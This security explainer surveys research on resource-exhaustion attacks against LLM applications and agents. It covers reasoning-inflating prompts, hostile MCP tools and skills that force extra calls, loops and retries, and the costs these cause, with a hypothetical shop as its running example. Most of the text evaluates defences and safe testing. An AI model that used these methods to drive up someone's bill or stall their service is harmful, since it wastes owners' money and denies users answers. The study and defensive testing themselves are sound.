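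The ten models tested included Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The attacks produced an average of 18,759 output tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries. Liu and colleagues also report an amplification of 286.7, but this is the ratio of reply length to prompt length, so it reflects how little the attacker has to type. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, which used questions about web articles, ReasoningBomb raised o1's reasoning only from 920 tokens to 1,100. This may be because its prompts are meant to be used alone, not added to someone else's question.

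The published amplification factors use different baselines, so this table instead shows what each output length would cost the shop, assuming its normal 2,000 input tokens and ignoring the length of the attack text.

| Method | Needs the target's weights? | Output tokens in one published result | Cost at the shop's prices | Compared with a normal call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | Yes | 3,920 (Samantha) | $0.065 | 6 times |
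| AutoDoS | No | 16,384 (GPT-4o) | $0.252 | 24 times |
| Excessive Reasoning Attack | Yes | 2,074 (8B model based on DeepSeek-R1) | $0.037 | 3.5 times |
| OverThink | No | 7,480 (o1) | $0.118 | 11 times |
| ThinkTrap | No | 4,096 (the test's limit) | $0.067 | 6 times |
| ReasoningBomb | No, but needs those of an open model | 18,759 (average) | $0.287 | 27 times |

None of these reaches 32,000 tokens, so the 46-fold call is closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

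### Measuring the increase fairly

The choice of ordinary request can change the result more than the choice of attack, as Kumar and colleagues' figures for o1 show. The last column is calculated from their token counts at the shop's prices.

| Questions about | Reasoning tokens, ordinary | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Rise in reasoning | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short encyclopaedia passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 34 times |
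| Full web articles | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 4 times |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times | 5 times |

The attack produced about the same amount of reasoning each time. The factor of 46 comes from passages so easy that o1 normally does very little reasoning about them. The shop's factor is also 46, but this is a coincidence. With full articles, the cost rose only fourfold because each call already included the cost of reading more than 7,000 tokens.

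The tester should therefore match each hostile question with an ordinary one on the same subject, and send both to the same model with the same settings. Adding harmless text of the same length as the attack text gives a useful second control. When Si and colleagues added ten random tokens to one set of maths problems, one model's reasoning rose from 379 tokens to 532, so some of the increase under attack may come from adding any odd text.

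Each question also needs several runs, each in a new conversation. Dong and colleagues found that replies to Engorgio prompts tended to be either short or close to the limit, which makes a single average misleading. Suppose a hostile question gets 400 tokens in seven runs out of ten and 32,000 in the other three. The median is 400, which looks harmless, but the mean, which determines the bill, is 9,880. The report should give both, along with the share of runs that reached the limit.

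*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents, includes failed and timed-out runs in its results. Including them matters for single calls too, because the runs that time out often use the most resources.

Tests should measure more than token counts. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite calls for studies to report tokens, delay, price, the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity together. These measures can rise by different amounts even within one test. In Si and colleagues' test on the 8B model, reasoning rose 3.3-fold, but total output rose only 2.5-fold because the visible answers got shorter. Delay also rose 2.5-fold, and energy use rose 2.7-fold. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026), which uses role-playing prompts to prolong reasoning, counts input, reasoning and visible output separately, as the shop's tester should.

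An attacker has to pay to find the prompt as well as to send it. If someone spent $0.44 on a ThinkTrap search and the resulting prompt made the shop's assistant write 4,096 tokens, each call would cost the shop about $0.057 more than normal. After eight calls, the shop's extra cost would exceed what the attacker spent. If the attacker ran the search through the shop's free chat window, the shop would pay for the search too.

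Long replies take time, so how fast an attacker can spend money depends on how many calls can run at once. At 100 tokens a second, a 32,000-token reply takes 320 seconds, so an attacker would need about 18 such replies running at once to spend $100 of the shop's money in an hour. A tester should record how many calls the application allows at the same time.

### What a hard output cap does

A cap on output limits the price of a call if it includes reasoning tokens. If the shop capped output at 4,000 tokens, a call with normal input would cost at most $0.066, about six times the usual price. How much the cap helps depends on the method used to make the call expensive.

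Engorgio and AutoDoS keep the model writing until it reaches an output limit, so lowering that limit reduces the damage almost in proportion. A cap of 4,000 tokens would not affect the Excessive Reasoning Attack, because its replies averaged about 2,000. The original sponge examples also increase the computation needed to process the input, which an output cap does not limit.

With OverThink, an honest customer hits the cap. If the puzzle in the courier's tracking update uses up the allowance, the customer may get a partial answer or none, and the shop still pays for the reasoning.

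For ReasoningBomb, the effect depends on how much of the traffic is hostile. If a fraction *f* of calls is hostile and each costs *r* times as much as an ordinary call, the hostile calls' share of the total cost is

*fr* / (*fr* + 1 − *f*).

If 10% of the shop's calls were hostile and each cost 46 times the normal price, those calls would account for 84% of its spending, or 41% with the 4,000-token cap. Liu and colleagues simulated 10% hostile traffic with replies capped at 32,000 tokens. The hostile calls took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the system could handle.

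ThinkTrap tested several output caps on its small server. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, 256 still left the service much slower, and only 128 kept it stable. If every reply ran to its cap, ten requests a minute would come to about 21 tokens a second at 128 tokens each and 43 at 256, so the server probably reached its capacity somewhere between those rates. A faster server could handle a much higher cap, but the safe cap for this one was too short to be useful, since it would cut off even the shop's normal 300-token reply before the halfway point.

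## How agents and tools multiply the cost

A cap on output limits the price of a single model call, but an agent can call the model again after every tool result, and each new call sends everything that came before. The bill then depends mostly on how many calls the agent makes and how much text its tools return.

### Why the bill grows with the square of the steps

Suppose a session with the shop's assistant starts at the usual *P* = 2,000 input tokens, and each step adds *T* = 1,000 more, about twice what an order record adds. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 3,000 and the third 4,000. If the session lasts 30 calls, the model reads the first tool return 29 times, the second 28 times and the last one once. The provider charges for every reading, and the readings add up to

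29 + 28 + … + 1 = 30 × 29 / 2 = 435.

For *N* calls the sum is *N*(*N* − 1)/2. The model also reads the starting text *N* times, which gives the agent-loop formula again:

*NP* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

The total here is 60,000 + 435,000 = 495,000 tokens, or about $1.49, even though the last call reads only 31,000. Doubling the session to 60 calls would raise the total to 1,890,000 tokens and the cost to $5.67, nearly four times as much.

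The cost also depends on when text arrives. The 30-call session contains 29,000 tokens of added text. If a single tool return delivered all of it and the assistant then answered, the two calls would read 33,000 tokens and cost $0.10. If the first return delivered all of it and 28 nearly empty returns followed, the 30 calls would read 901,000 tokens and cost $2.70. An attacker can therefore run up the largest bill with one large return early and many small steps after it. A check on the size of recent returns would miss this.

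Most agent software limits the number of steps. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) lists the limits in three set-ups that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Two stop after 40 rounds, and LangGraph, a popular framework, stops after 25 steps by default. LangGraph counts the model's turn and the tool's turn as separate steps, so its limit allows about 13 model calls. If each model call adds 1,000 tokens, the shop would pay at most $0.31 with the LangGraph limit and $2.58 with the 40-round limit.

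Without a step limit, a session can continue until the context window is full. A window of 200,000 tokens would allow 199 calls, costing about $60. If the software summarises old messages when the window fills up, the agent can continue indefinitely.

### What the discount for stored input changes

The provider's discount for repeated text matters a great deal here, because an agent's calls consist mostly of such text. An older price list from Anthropic includes a model at the shop's prices. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost $3 per million tokens for ordinary input, $3.75 for input that the provider stored for five minutes, and $0.30 for reading stored input back. In the 30-call session, the provider would store 31,000 different tokens once and read 464,000 back:

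- storing: 31,000 × $3.75 / 1,000,000 = $0.116
- reading: 464,000 × $0.30 / 1,000,000 = $0.139
- total: $0.255

| Calls | Tokens in the last call | Tokens in all calls | Cost without the discount | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 | $0.20 | $0.06 |
| 30 | 31,000 | 495,000 | $1.49 | $0.26 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 | $15.45 | $1.89 |

The discount cuts the quadratic term to a tenth of its full price but doesn't remove it. At 100 calls, reading stored text still makes up 80% of the discounted bill.

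Some newer models have much larger discounts. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reading stored text with Claude Fable 5.2, which is one fortieth of the ordinary input price and implies an ordinary price of $8. The 30-call session would cost $3.96 on that model without the discount and about $0.40 with it.

The discount also ends when the stored text expires. Anthropic stores text for five minutes at the lower storage price, or for an hour at twice the ordinary input price. If a hostile tool took six minutes to answer each call, the five-minute storage would expire between calls, and the shop would pay the storage price for the whole context each time. The session would then cost $1.86, more than it would without storage. A short timeout on tool calls prevents this.

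Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured the discount in working sessions. It cut the bill by 50% on Mistral but by only 0.9% on Groq, where 2% of the input came from storage. A tester should therefore check the stored and ordinary token counts in the usage records rather than assume that the discount applied.

### What a hostile tool can enlarge

Zhang, Xia and colleagues built the test system DoW-Bench to measure attacks through tool returns. The attacker either made a tool that the agent may already use or broke into the tool's server, and controls only the text the tool returns.

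An attacker in this position can increase the input the agent keeps, the output the model writes, and the number of steps. The researchers tested six attacks that combine these in different ways.

| Attack | What the tool returns | What mainly grows | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Padding and a cue to call again | Kept input | $1.29 | $3.40 |
| Polymorphic | The same, with changing format and length | Kept input | $1.07 | $2.99 |
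| Cross-tool | A cue to check with another tool | Steps | $0.36 | $1.07 |
| Stealth | Short replies at first, longer ones later | Kept input | $0.58 | $0.72 |
| Weaponised output | Requests for long written analyses | Output | $0.06 | $0.81 |
| Adaptive | Longer replies for as long as the agent continues | Kept input | $0.08 | $1.37 |
| None (harmless session) | An ordinary answer | – | $0.014 | $0.025 |

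The main measurements cover 243 runs on six model families, all now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, Nemotron and Qwen 3. The costs in the table come from a smaller group of 78 sessions on services with a listed price. Only three of these sessions used the cross-tool attack, and only three used the weaponised output. Of the 69 attacked sessions in this group, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the average was $0.82.

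At that average, an attacker would need about 122 sessions to cost a victim $100. Honest users, not the attacker, start these sessions whenever they ask something that needs the tool, so the loss depends on how popular the tool is. A widely used tool could reach 122 sessions very quickly.

### Why a factor of 14,293 sounds worse than the bill

The factor of 14,293 comes from a direct attack on Mistral Large. Dividing a session's total input by the input of its first call gives, in terms of the formula above,

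*N* + (*T*/*P*) × *N*(*N* − 1)/2,

so the factor rises as the first call gets smaller. The shop's 30-call session has a factor of about 248. If the same session had started from 100 tokens instead of 2,000, the factor would be 4,380, but the bill would *fall* from $1.49 to $1.31.

DoW-Bench started each session with a message of 2 to 10 tokens. The first call also included whatever the software added, but the divisor was still small. For the shop to reach a factor of 14,293, its assistant would have to read 28.6 million tokens, which would cost about $86 without the discount. The most expensive session the researchers priced cost $3.40.

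Harmless sessions also have large factors by this measure, because any agent that uses tools rereads its context.

| Model | Harmless session, median factor | Direct attack, median factor | Attack compared with harmless | Highest factor in any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 162 times | 11,116 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 107 | 3 times | 402 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 | 0.9 times | 2,437 |
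| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 | 183 times | 14,293 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 | 65 times | 5,750 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 834 | 834 times | 1,461 |

Qwen's factor of 834 is high mostly because its harmless sessions, which set the baseline, ended after a single call. On Llama, the direct attack consumed no more than ordinary use because all nine runs ended within two turns. The stealth and adaptive attacks kept Llama running longer and reached average factors of 386 and 117.

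The number of steps seems to matter more than the padding. Across the models and attacks, the cost multiplier rose with the number of turns (a correlation of 0.79). In a separate set of sessions on two newer models, every session made exactly four tool calls, whether or not the tool was hostile, and the hostile sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the harmless ones. Padding has little time to build up over four calls, so these sessions probably understate its effect in longer ones. Still, the results suggest that an attacker gains most by making the agent take more steps.

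Results also varied widely between runs of the same attack. In the polymorphic attack on Llama, at least half of the 11 runs stopped after the first call, and one reached 2,437 calls. A tester who ran the attack once would most likely conclude that the agent was safe.

### Attacks that lengthen the chain of calls

**Forced verification.** Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered ordinary MCP tools to withhold the answer until the agent had completed several rounds of a made-up procedure. In each round the agent had to write out a long list of numbers. If it abbreviated the list, the tool returned an error and the agent had to repeat the round. After the last round the tool returned the real answer, so in most cases the user still got a correct reply. The researchers used an automated search to find the wording that kept each model going longest.

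The attack multiplied output by the largest factor, 658, for Mistral Large, which went from 87 output tokens per question with the honest version of the tool to 57,255. ByteDance's Seed model wrote the most under attack on that set of questions, 85,037 tokens per question, but had the smallest factor, about 66, because it already wrote 1,298 with the honest version.

These counts leave out the input. If the 57,255 tokens came from six equal rounds, the output would cost $0.86 at the shop's prices, and rereading the lists on later calls, including the one that writes the final answer, would add about $0.60. The experiments ran in a simulator, with one tool per question and models on the researchers' own server. Ordinary work on that server ran at about half its usual speed during the attack, so a company that hosts its own model would also face delays.

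**Loops between tools.** In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 hostile tools to an agent's list without changing the existing ones. Each does something trivial, such as repeating text or ticking off a checklist, and its reply directs the agent to the next tool. The last reply sends the agent back to the first tool, creating a loop in which no single call looks odd.

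The test used Qwen-Code, a working coding agent, and seven programming problems that every model could solve without the added tools. The counts include input and output.

| Model | Tokens without the hostile tools | Tokens with them | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 11 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 |
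| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101 |

MiniMax-M2 has the largest factor, but GLM-4.6 used five times as many tokens. At the shop's input price without the discount, GLM-4.6's average session would cost about $101. The set-up allowed 1,000 turns, far more than the 25 or 40 steps above, and the software had to forcibly stop some runs before they produced an answer. A simpler agent in the same study reached a factor of at most 14.6.

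The loops sometimes reduced accuracy too. Most models stayed about as accurate as before on science questions, but three models' accuracy fell below 10% on one set of coding tasks. The researchers also tried suppressing words such as "Wait" that lead a model into more reasoning, but resource use still rose by a factor of up to 15. Shortening the reasoning at each step does little when the extra use comes from the number of steps.

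**Hostile skills.** *Clawdrain* also uses forced verification, but in a real agent, the assistant OpenClaw. Dong, Lu and colleagues put the procedure into a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task. They installed the skill in OpenClaw and ran it on three commercial models at three levels of difficulty.

| Model | Ordinary request | Hardest level | Increase in cost | Increase in input | Correct answer? |
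|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 15 times | 16 times | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 3 times | 3 times | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5 times | 5 times | No |

The increases were far smaller than in the simulator, partly because a real agent can run code. Gemini and DeepSeek wrote short scripts to produce the lists of numbers. At the hardest level, Gemini had to supply five lists of 2,000 numbers, yet it wrote only 1,273 tokens in total. Most of the extra cost came from rereading the context.

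An ordinary request already used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, because OpenClaw sends a long system prompt and descriptions of all its skills with every call. The reported costs are upper limits, since the researchers used list prices without the discount for cached text. Leaving out the discount probably has little effect on Gemini's factor, because about 91% of its input was cached both with and without the attack. An earlier version of the study reported a factor of 6 to 7, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues still quote.

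A tool can also prolong a session even when its output is accurate. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that sell an agent by subscription, so the company rather than the customer pays for extra calls. The attacker is a customer who supplies a status tool and asks the agent to confirm that a background process has finished. Other updates keep arriving but the process stays unfinished, so the agent keeps checking.

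In one task, creating a channel and posting a message, the agent normally made 5 tool calls. Under attack it made 200 in each of three repetitions, stopping only because the test allowed no more. It completed the original task correctly each time. The largest increase in the study was about 94-fold, measured in API requests rather than tokens. That figure is not an average, and it comes from a selected set of tasks.

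Counting calls can understate how much a bill grows. Suppose the shop's assistant went from 5 calls to 200, and each status reply added only 100 tokens. The number of calls would rise 40-fold, but the input would rise 217-fold, from 11,000 tokens to 2.39 million.

**Repeated errors.** In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) list three kinds of attack on an agent's token use: text that stays in the context, oversized tool returns, and errors that make the agent try again. Errors may be the easiest to arrange, since a tool that keeps failing looks like an ordinary fault. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue of accidental overruns. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compares three set-ups, and in each the model decides whether to retry a failed tool, so the step limit may be the only thing that ends the loop.

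An attacker can also make each step slower instead of adding steps. *OTora*, a framework for red-teaming agents, increased reasoning tokens up to tenfold in shopping, email and computer-operating agents, while their task accuracy stayed nearly the same.

### Why the published factors cannot be ranked

The headline figures range from 16 to 14,293, but they measure different things in different settings, so they don't rank the attacks by strength.

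| Study | Highest factor | What it counts | Baseline | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | 14,293 | Input over the session | First call of the same session | Test system calling real model services |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output | Same question with the honest tool | Simulator |
| Lee and colleagues | 142 | Input and output | Same problems without the 14 hostile tools | Working coding agent, 1,000 turns allowed |
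| Yu and colleagues | 94 | Requests | Same task with the attack absent or inactive | Selected benchmark tasks |
| Dong, Lu and colleagues | 16 | Input | An ordinary request | Working assistant with commercial models |

The shop's own figures show how much the choice of measure matters. An ordinary question about an order takes two calls, which read 4,450 tokens and write about 350. Suppose a hostile tool stretches this to the 30-call session above, and the model writes 50 tokens for each tool request and 300 for the final answer. That one session has six different factors:

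| Measure | Baseline | Attacked session | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 350 | 1,750 | 5 |
| Model calls | 2 | 30 | 15 |
| Cost, with the discount for stored text | $0.015 | $0.28 | 19 |
| Cost, without the discount | $0.019 | $1.51 | 81 |
| Input tokens, against an ordinary session | 4,450 | 495,000 | 111 |
| Input tokens, against the first call | 2,000 | 495,000 | 248 |

Converting everything to money would help, but most of the studies don't report enough to do so. Their step limits also differ, and when a loop never ends by itself, the limit determines the factor, as with Yu and colleagues' 200 calls. Of the five, *Clawdrain* is probably the best guide to what an owner would pay in practice, because it used a complete agent and commercial models, but its numbers apply to one assistant with unusually long prompts.

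### Flaws in the agent's own code

An agent can also exhaust the server it runs on. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, built a tool called AgentDoS that searches an agent's source code for such flaws. It looks for memory and disk exhaustion, so its findings would not necessarily appear on a model bill, though they fall under OWASP's Unbounded Consumption as well. AgentDoS works as follows:

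1. It finds every place where the agent stores data, and works out whether the agent deletes the data after the reply, at the end of the chat, or never.
2. It drops the places that a user's input cannot affect and those where the code already limits the size.
3. For each remaining place, a language model writes an ordinary-looking request that should trigger it, such as a request to download a file.
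4. The software sends the request, measures the memory or disk space used, and has the model rewrite the most promising requests until the agent stops responding or 20 minutes pass.

AgentDoS continues in the same chat or opens a new one, depending on when the agent deletes the data. One agent limited each download to 30 seconds and each chat to about ten messages, but never deleted the files. An attacker could fill the disk by opening one chat after another, without breaking either limit.

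The researchers ran AgentDoS on 20 open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen of the flaws now have CVE numbers, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. The tool missed two flaws that the researchers know of. Testing each agent took about six hours of computing and $44 in model charges. The agents ran in containers with the least hardware they needed, typically 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk, so a larger server would take longer to fill.

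One of the flaws is nearly the reverse of the attacks in DoW-Bench. The agent kept every tool result in memory until the chat ended but by default did not send this history to the model. The provider therefore never charged for it again, and the context window did not limit its size, so it could grow until the server ran out of memory. Token counts would have shown nothing unusual, so testers should also record memory and disk use.

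### Reproducing the effect safely

A tester can simulate a hostile tool by replacing the order lookup in the shop's staging copy with a stand-in that returns an invented order and harmless filler of a chosen length. For a chosen number of calls, the stand-in indicates that the record has another page. It then returns an ordinary answer and stops.

With 1,000 added tokens a step and no discount, the formula predicts that sessions of 5, 10 and 20 calls will use 20,000, 65,000 and 230,000 input tokens and cost about $0.06, $0.20 and $0.69. Ten runs of each cost less than $10 in total, including output, and the tester can extrapolate to longer sessions instead of paying for them. If the measured totals match the predictions, the shop's software is sending the whole history with every call. If they rise in proportion to the number of steps, the software is shortening the history somewhere.

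A control run helps separate the effect of the padding from that of the extra steps. If the stand-in returns its usual amount of text over 20 calls, adding 450 tokens a step, the session's input should total 125,500 tokens. The extra steps multiply the input by about 28 compared with an ordinary two-call session, which uses 4,450 tokens, and the padding multiplies it by a further 1.8.

Some sessions will end early because the model judges that it has enough information. The average should include them, along with runs that fail or time out. The log for each call should show ordinary, stored and output tokens, and the log for each session should show why the session ended and whether the customer got a correct answer.

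The limits have to work even if the model behaves unexpectedly. The stand-in stops prolonging the session after the agreed number of calls, but the agent might still call another tool, so the software that sends the calls needs its own limit on them. The staging copy's separate key and the test plan's $50 ceiling are backups for both limits. Dong, Lu and colleagues used their own accounts, started each session by hand, watched the billing and switched off OpenClaw's scheduled tasks, which could otherwise have triggered the skill unattended. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also limited turns and spending, and answered some later questions at no cost by recalculating from recorded token counts.

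The stand-in shows the shop's cost if an attacker controlled its whole lookup tool, but the courier company controls only one field in the order record. The tester should therefore also send a long tracking update through the shop's real intake process and check how much of it reaches the model. If the order software cuts the field to 200 characters, the courier can add perhaps 50 tokens per step, and the model would read about 135,000 tokens over 20 calls instead of 230,000.

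## Whether limits on use and spending hold

A system's owner can set limits to control expensive calls and long agent sessions. How much a limit helps depends on what it counts, whose use it combines, and whether it takes effect before or after the provider charges for the call. Each kind of limit leaves a gap that a tester can look for.

| Limit | What it counts | Whom it usually covers | When it acts | Gap to test |
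|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Requests per minute | An account or network address | Before the call | A 32,000-token reply counts the same as a 300-token one |
| Input limit | Tokens in one message | One call | Before the call | Tool returns and old messages may not count |
| Output cap | Tokens the model writes | One call | During the call | It may leave out reasoning tokens, and the number of calls stays unlimited |
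| Timeout | Seconds | One call or tool | During the call | The provider may charge for a reply that the shop abandoned |
| Step limit | Model calls or tool calls | One session | Before the next call | Later steps cost more than early ones |
| Session cap | Tokens or money | One conversation | Usually after each call | A visitor can open another conversation |
| Account quota | Tokens or money | One account, per day or month | Usually after each call | A visitor can open another account |
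| Organisation cap | Money | All users together | Often after a delay | One attacker can use it up for everyone |

### Counting requests, and counting people

OWASP's AI Exchange suggests judging a rate limit by how long it would delay an attack. If the shop allows each visitor one question a minute, a visitor who asks normal questions needs about 6.6 days to cost it $100. If each question sets off a 32,000-token reply, the visitor reaches $100 after 206 questions, in less than three and a half hours. A limit of one call at a time would help more, since 206 such replies in a row, at 320 seconds each, take over 18 hours.

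A limit on each session or account is less effective when visitors can easily get new ones. With a $1 cap on each conversation and no other limit, a visitor who opens 100 conversations can cost the shop $100. OWASP recommends counting each user's requests and limiting the total across all users. It suggests identifying visitors without accounts by network address or device fingerprint, both of which are approximate. It also suggests making accounts harder to create, for example by verifying identity.

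A bug in the shop's code cannot bypass a provider's own spending cap. But Khan points out that such a cap cannot divide the money between the agents in one session or add up spending across several providers. The shop would need its own counters to do either.

Those counters can miss calls. In one incident Khan catalogued, a token limiter did not run on every pass of the agent's loop. In another, a component that monitored the agent sent as many as 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. A cap on the main agent's calls would not have counted those tokens. In six of the catalogue's entries, frameworks silently dropped options meant for the provider, so a limit set in a configuration file may never take effect.

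### Checks before and after the charge

The simplest spending cap adds up the cost after each call and refuses the next call once the total reaches the cap, so the total can exceed the cap by up to the price of the last call. If the shop caps each conversation at $1 and each reply at 4,000 tokens, a call with normal input costs at most $0.066, so a conversation can cost up to about $1.07. Without the cap on replies, a 32,000-token reply could bring the total to nearly $1.49.

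To prevent the overshoot, the software can reserve the highest possible price of a call before sending it, refuse the call if the remaining budget is too small, and return the unused part afterwards. Khan tested this approach against five other set-ups on a retry loop with a cap of $0.02. Three were common agent frameworks that limited only the number of steps, and two tracked money but checked it after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's own library, which reserves money first, never did.

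The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned the model's randomness off, so they amount to little more than one run per set-up. Another 160 runs of the library, most of them with some randomness, also stayed within the cap. The library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects some mistakes in handling a shared budget. But for a single agent, a four-line Python counter that reserved money in the same way did equally well.

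Agents that work in parallel can exceed a cap even when each one checks it. Khan gave three agents a shared budget of $0.0006, and each needed $0.00023. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending, so all three proceeded and spent a total of $0.00069. This happened in all 30 trials. The overspending stopped when the software let only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it. The catalogue has 11 entries involving this kind of parallel delegation.

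Reserving money for each call can leave part of the budget unused, because the software has to assume the worst about the call's price. Khan's default estimate averaged 6.2 times the actual price. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05, the library served 22 tasks and refused 18, after spending only $0.0404. Counting the tokens exactly made the estimates nearly right but delayed each call by one to two seconds, which is noticeable in a chat window but probably acceptable for an agent that works for minutes.

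Reservation also fails if the output cap does not cover reasoning tokens, so the tester has to check this on the model in use. If a customer closes the page halfway through a reply, the shop's counter may miss the charge because the provider's usage record never reaches the shop. Spending can also exceed the limit when each server keeps its own counter in memory. If the shop runs four copies of its server and each keeps its own $5 daily quota, one account may be able to spend $20.

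### Four limits working together

Zhang, Xia and colleagues, the DoW-Bench researchers, also tested a defence made of four limits. The software checks them before it sends a tool's return to the model. They ran it with three groups of settings:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, per call and per session | 8,000 and 20,000 | 20,000 and 50,000 | 100,000 and 200,000 |
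| Growth in input from one call to the next | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first call | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times the first call | 50,000 tokens, or 10 times the first call |
| Tool use, turns in a row and total calls | 3 and 10 | 5 and 15 | 10 and 30 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit gives an early warning because a large tool return shows up in the next call. It ignores increases of 2,000 tokens or less when comparing growth with the first call, because a short first message would otherwise make almost any answer look like excessive growth.

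The researchers replayed the logs of 41 recurring attacks against each group of settings, and the limits stopped all 41 every time. The growth limit contributed most. Without it, the defence took two to four more turns to stop five of the six types of attack, and those attacks cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much. Replaying a log is a fairly easy test for the defence, because the recorded attacker cannot respond to the limits.

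An attack can stay below any single threshold, so a system needs limits on several quantities. The researchers tested this with seven artificial logs, most of them written to avoid the growth limit, and the other limits stopped the ones that avoided it. The most expensive one cost $0.105, over the $0.10 spending limit, because the software checks the total between calls and a long reply had pushed it over. In 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23 before the next call, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

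False alarms were rare in short conversations. At the moderate setting, the growth limit fired in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, both of which had very small first messages. The runs covered the same 210 scenarios on five models and averaged about three turns each, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

A fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens stopped all six types of attack in the replay with no false alarms. However, it let through about 26% of the attacks' cost before stopping them, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth limit. A small organization that wants one simple rule could reasonably start with the ceiling.

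### What limits do to long tasks

The same defence interfered much more with harmless tasks that take many steps. At the moderate setting, the limit on tool use interrupted all 60 harmless tasks of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. The researchers then changed the rule so that it stopped a long run of tool calls only if the input was also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 tasks, and the full defence still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The $0.10 spending limit, which they had not changed, still cut off seven of the harmless tasks.

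The next experiment compared a fixed spending cap with one that rose with progress. Each of 24 long tasks had ten milestones that ordinary software could verify, and completion reports from the model or a tool did not count. The fixed cap was $0.10. The other cap rose to $0.13 after seven verified milestones and to $0.16 after ten.

| | Fixed $0.10 | More money after verified progress |
|---|---|---|
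| Tasks finished correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks the cap cut off | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

Verification may explain only part of the improvement, since the second version also had more money to spend. Zhang, Xia and colleagues did not test a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have let as many tasks finish. Verification does add protection under attack, because a hostile tool that keeps the agent busy without real progress cannot make it spend more than the first $0.10. The order of the runs also affected the results. Under the fixed cap, the agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when that version ran first and 9 of 12 when it ran second, probably because the provider had by then stored some of the text and charged less for it.

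Chen and colleagues combine several of these ideas in Bounded Autonomy. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, trusted software divides the task into steps and fixes their order.
2. Each step gets one token budget, based on what harmless runs needed. Retrying or replanning does not renew it.
3. Every model call goes through a gateway, which reserves the call's maximum tokens first and returns the unused ones afterwards.
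4. The software checks the business's own records to see whether a step is complete, then lets the next one begin.
5. If a step runs out of budget or gets stuck, the agent can draw on a recovery pool that holds 10% of the total. The pool allows three attempts per task and never refills.

They tested it on 127 customer-service tasks, some of them in airline, retail and telecom settings, with two models. The comparison agent had the same list of steps but none of the limits. Without an attack, the two agents finished about the same share of tasks and used about the same number of tokens. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash, one of the two models, at the highest strength of each attack:

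| Attack | Tokens saved by the defence | Change in share of tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Text that stays in the context | 22.5% | 14 points lower |
| One oversized tool return | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Repeated timeout errors | 5.1% | 5 points higher |

A simple limit on the size of tool returns might have achieved much of the 76.9% saving, but the researchers did not test one alone. The saving on repeated errors is small partly because the attack injected at most four of them. The other model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, saved a similar share of tokens on oversized returns, but it finished fewer tasks than the agent without limits under the strongest form of each of the three attacks.

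The defended agent needed the recovery pool to finish most of its tasks. Averaged over all attack strengths, it finished 21%, 23% and 31% of tasks under the three attacks without the pool, and 58%, 64% and 55% with it. A budget that only stops the agent would have left most of these customers without an answer, which may suit the attacker as well as a large bill would. The shop could set aside some money in the same way, but checking progress is harder when a customer asks a general question and there is no record to check.

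### Keeping, deleting or compressing history

An owner can also reduce the input to each call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 12 tasks in two versions, with two providers, under three policies for earlier tool returns. The agent either kept the returns in full, deleted them and left a marker showing where they came from, or compressed them into short lists of facts. Ordinary software wrote the lists, so compression needed no extra model call. In one version of each task, the returns contained a lot of filler, and in the other, each return held a record that the agent would need later.

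| Policy | How much more keeping everything cost (Mistral, Groq) | Tasks finished when earlier records mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | – | At least 10 of 12 on each provider |
| Delete | 36%, 22% | 2 of 12 on each provider |
| Compress | 30%, 21% | 10 of 12 and 11 of 12 |

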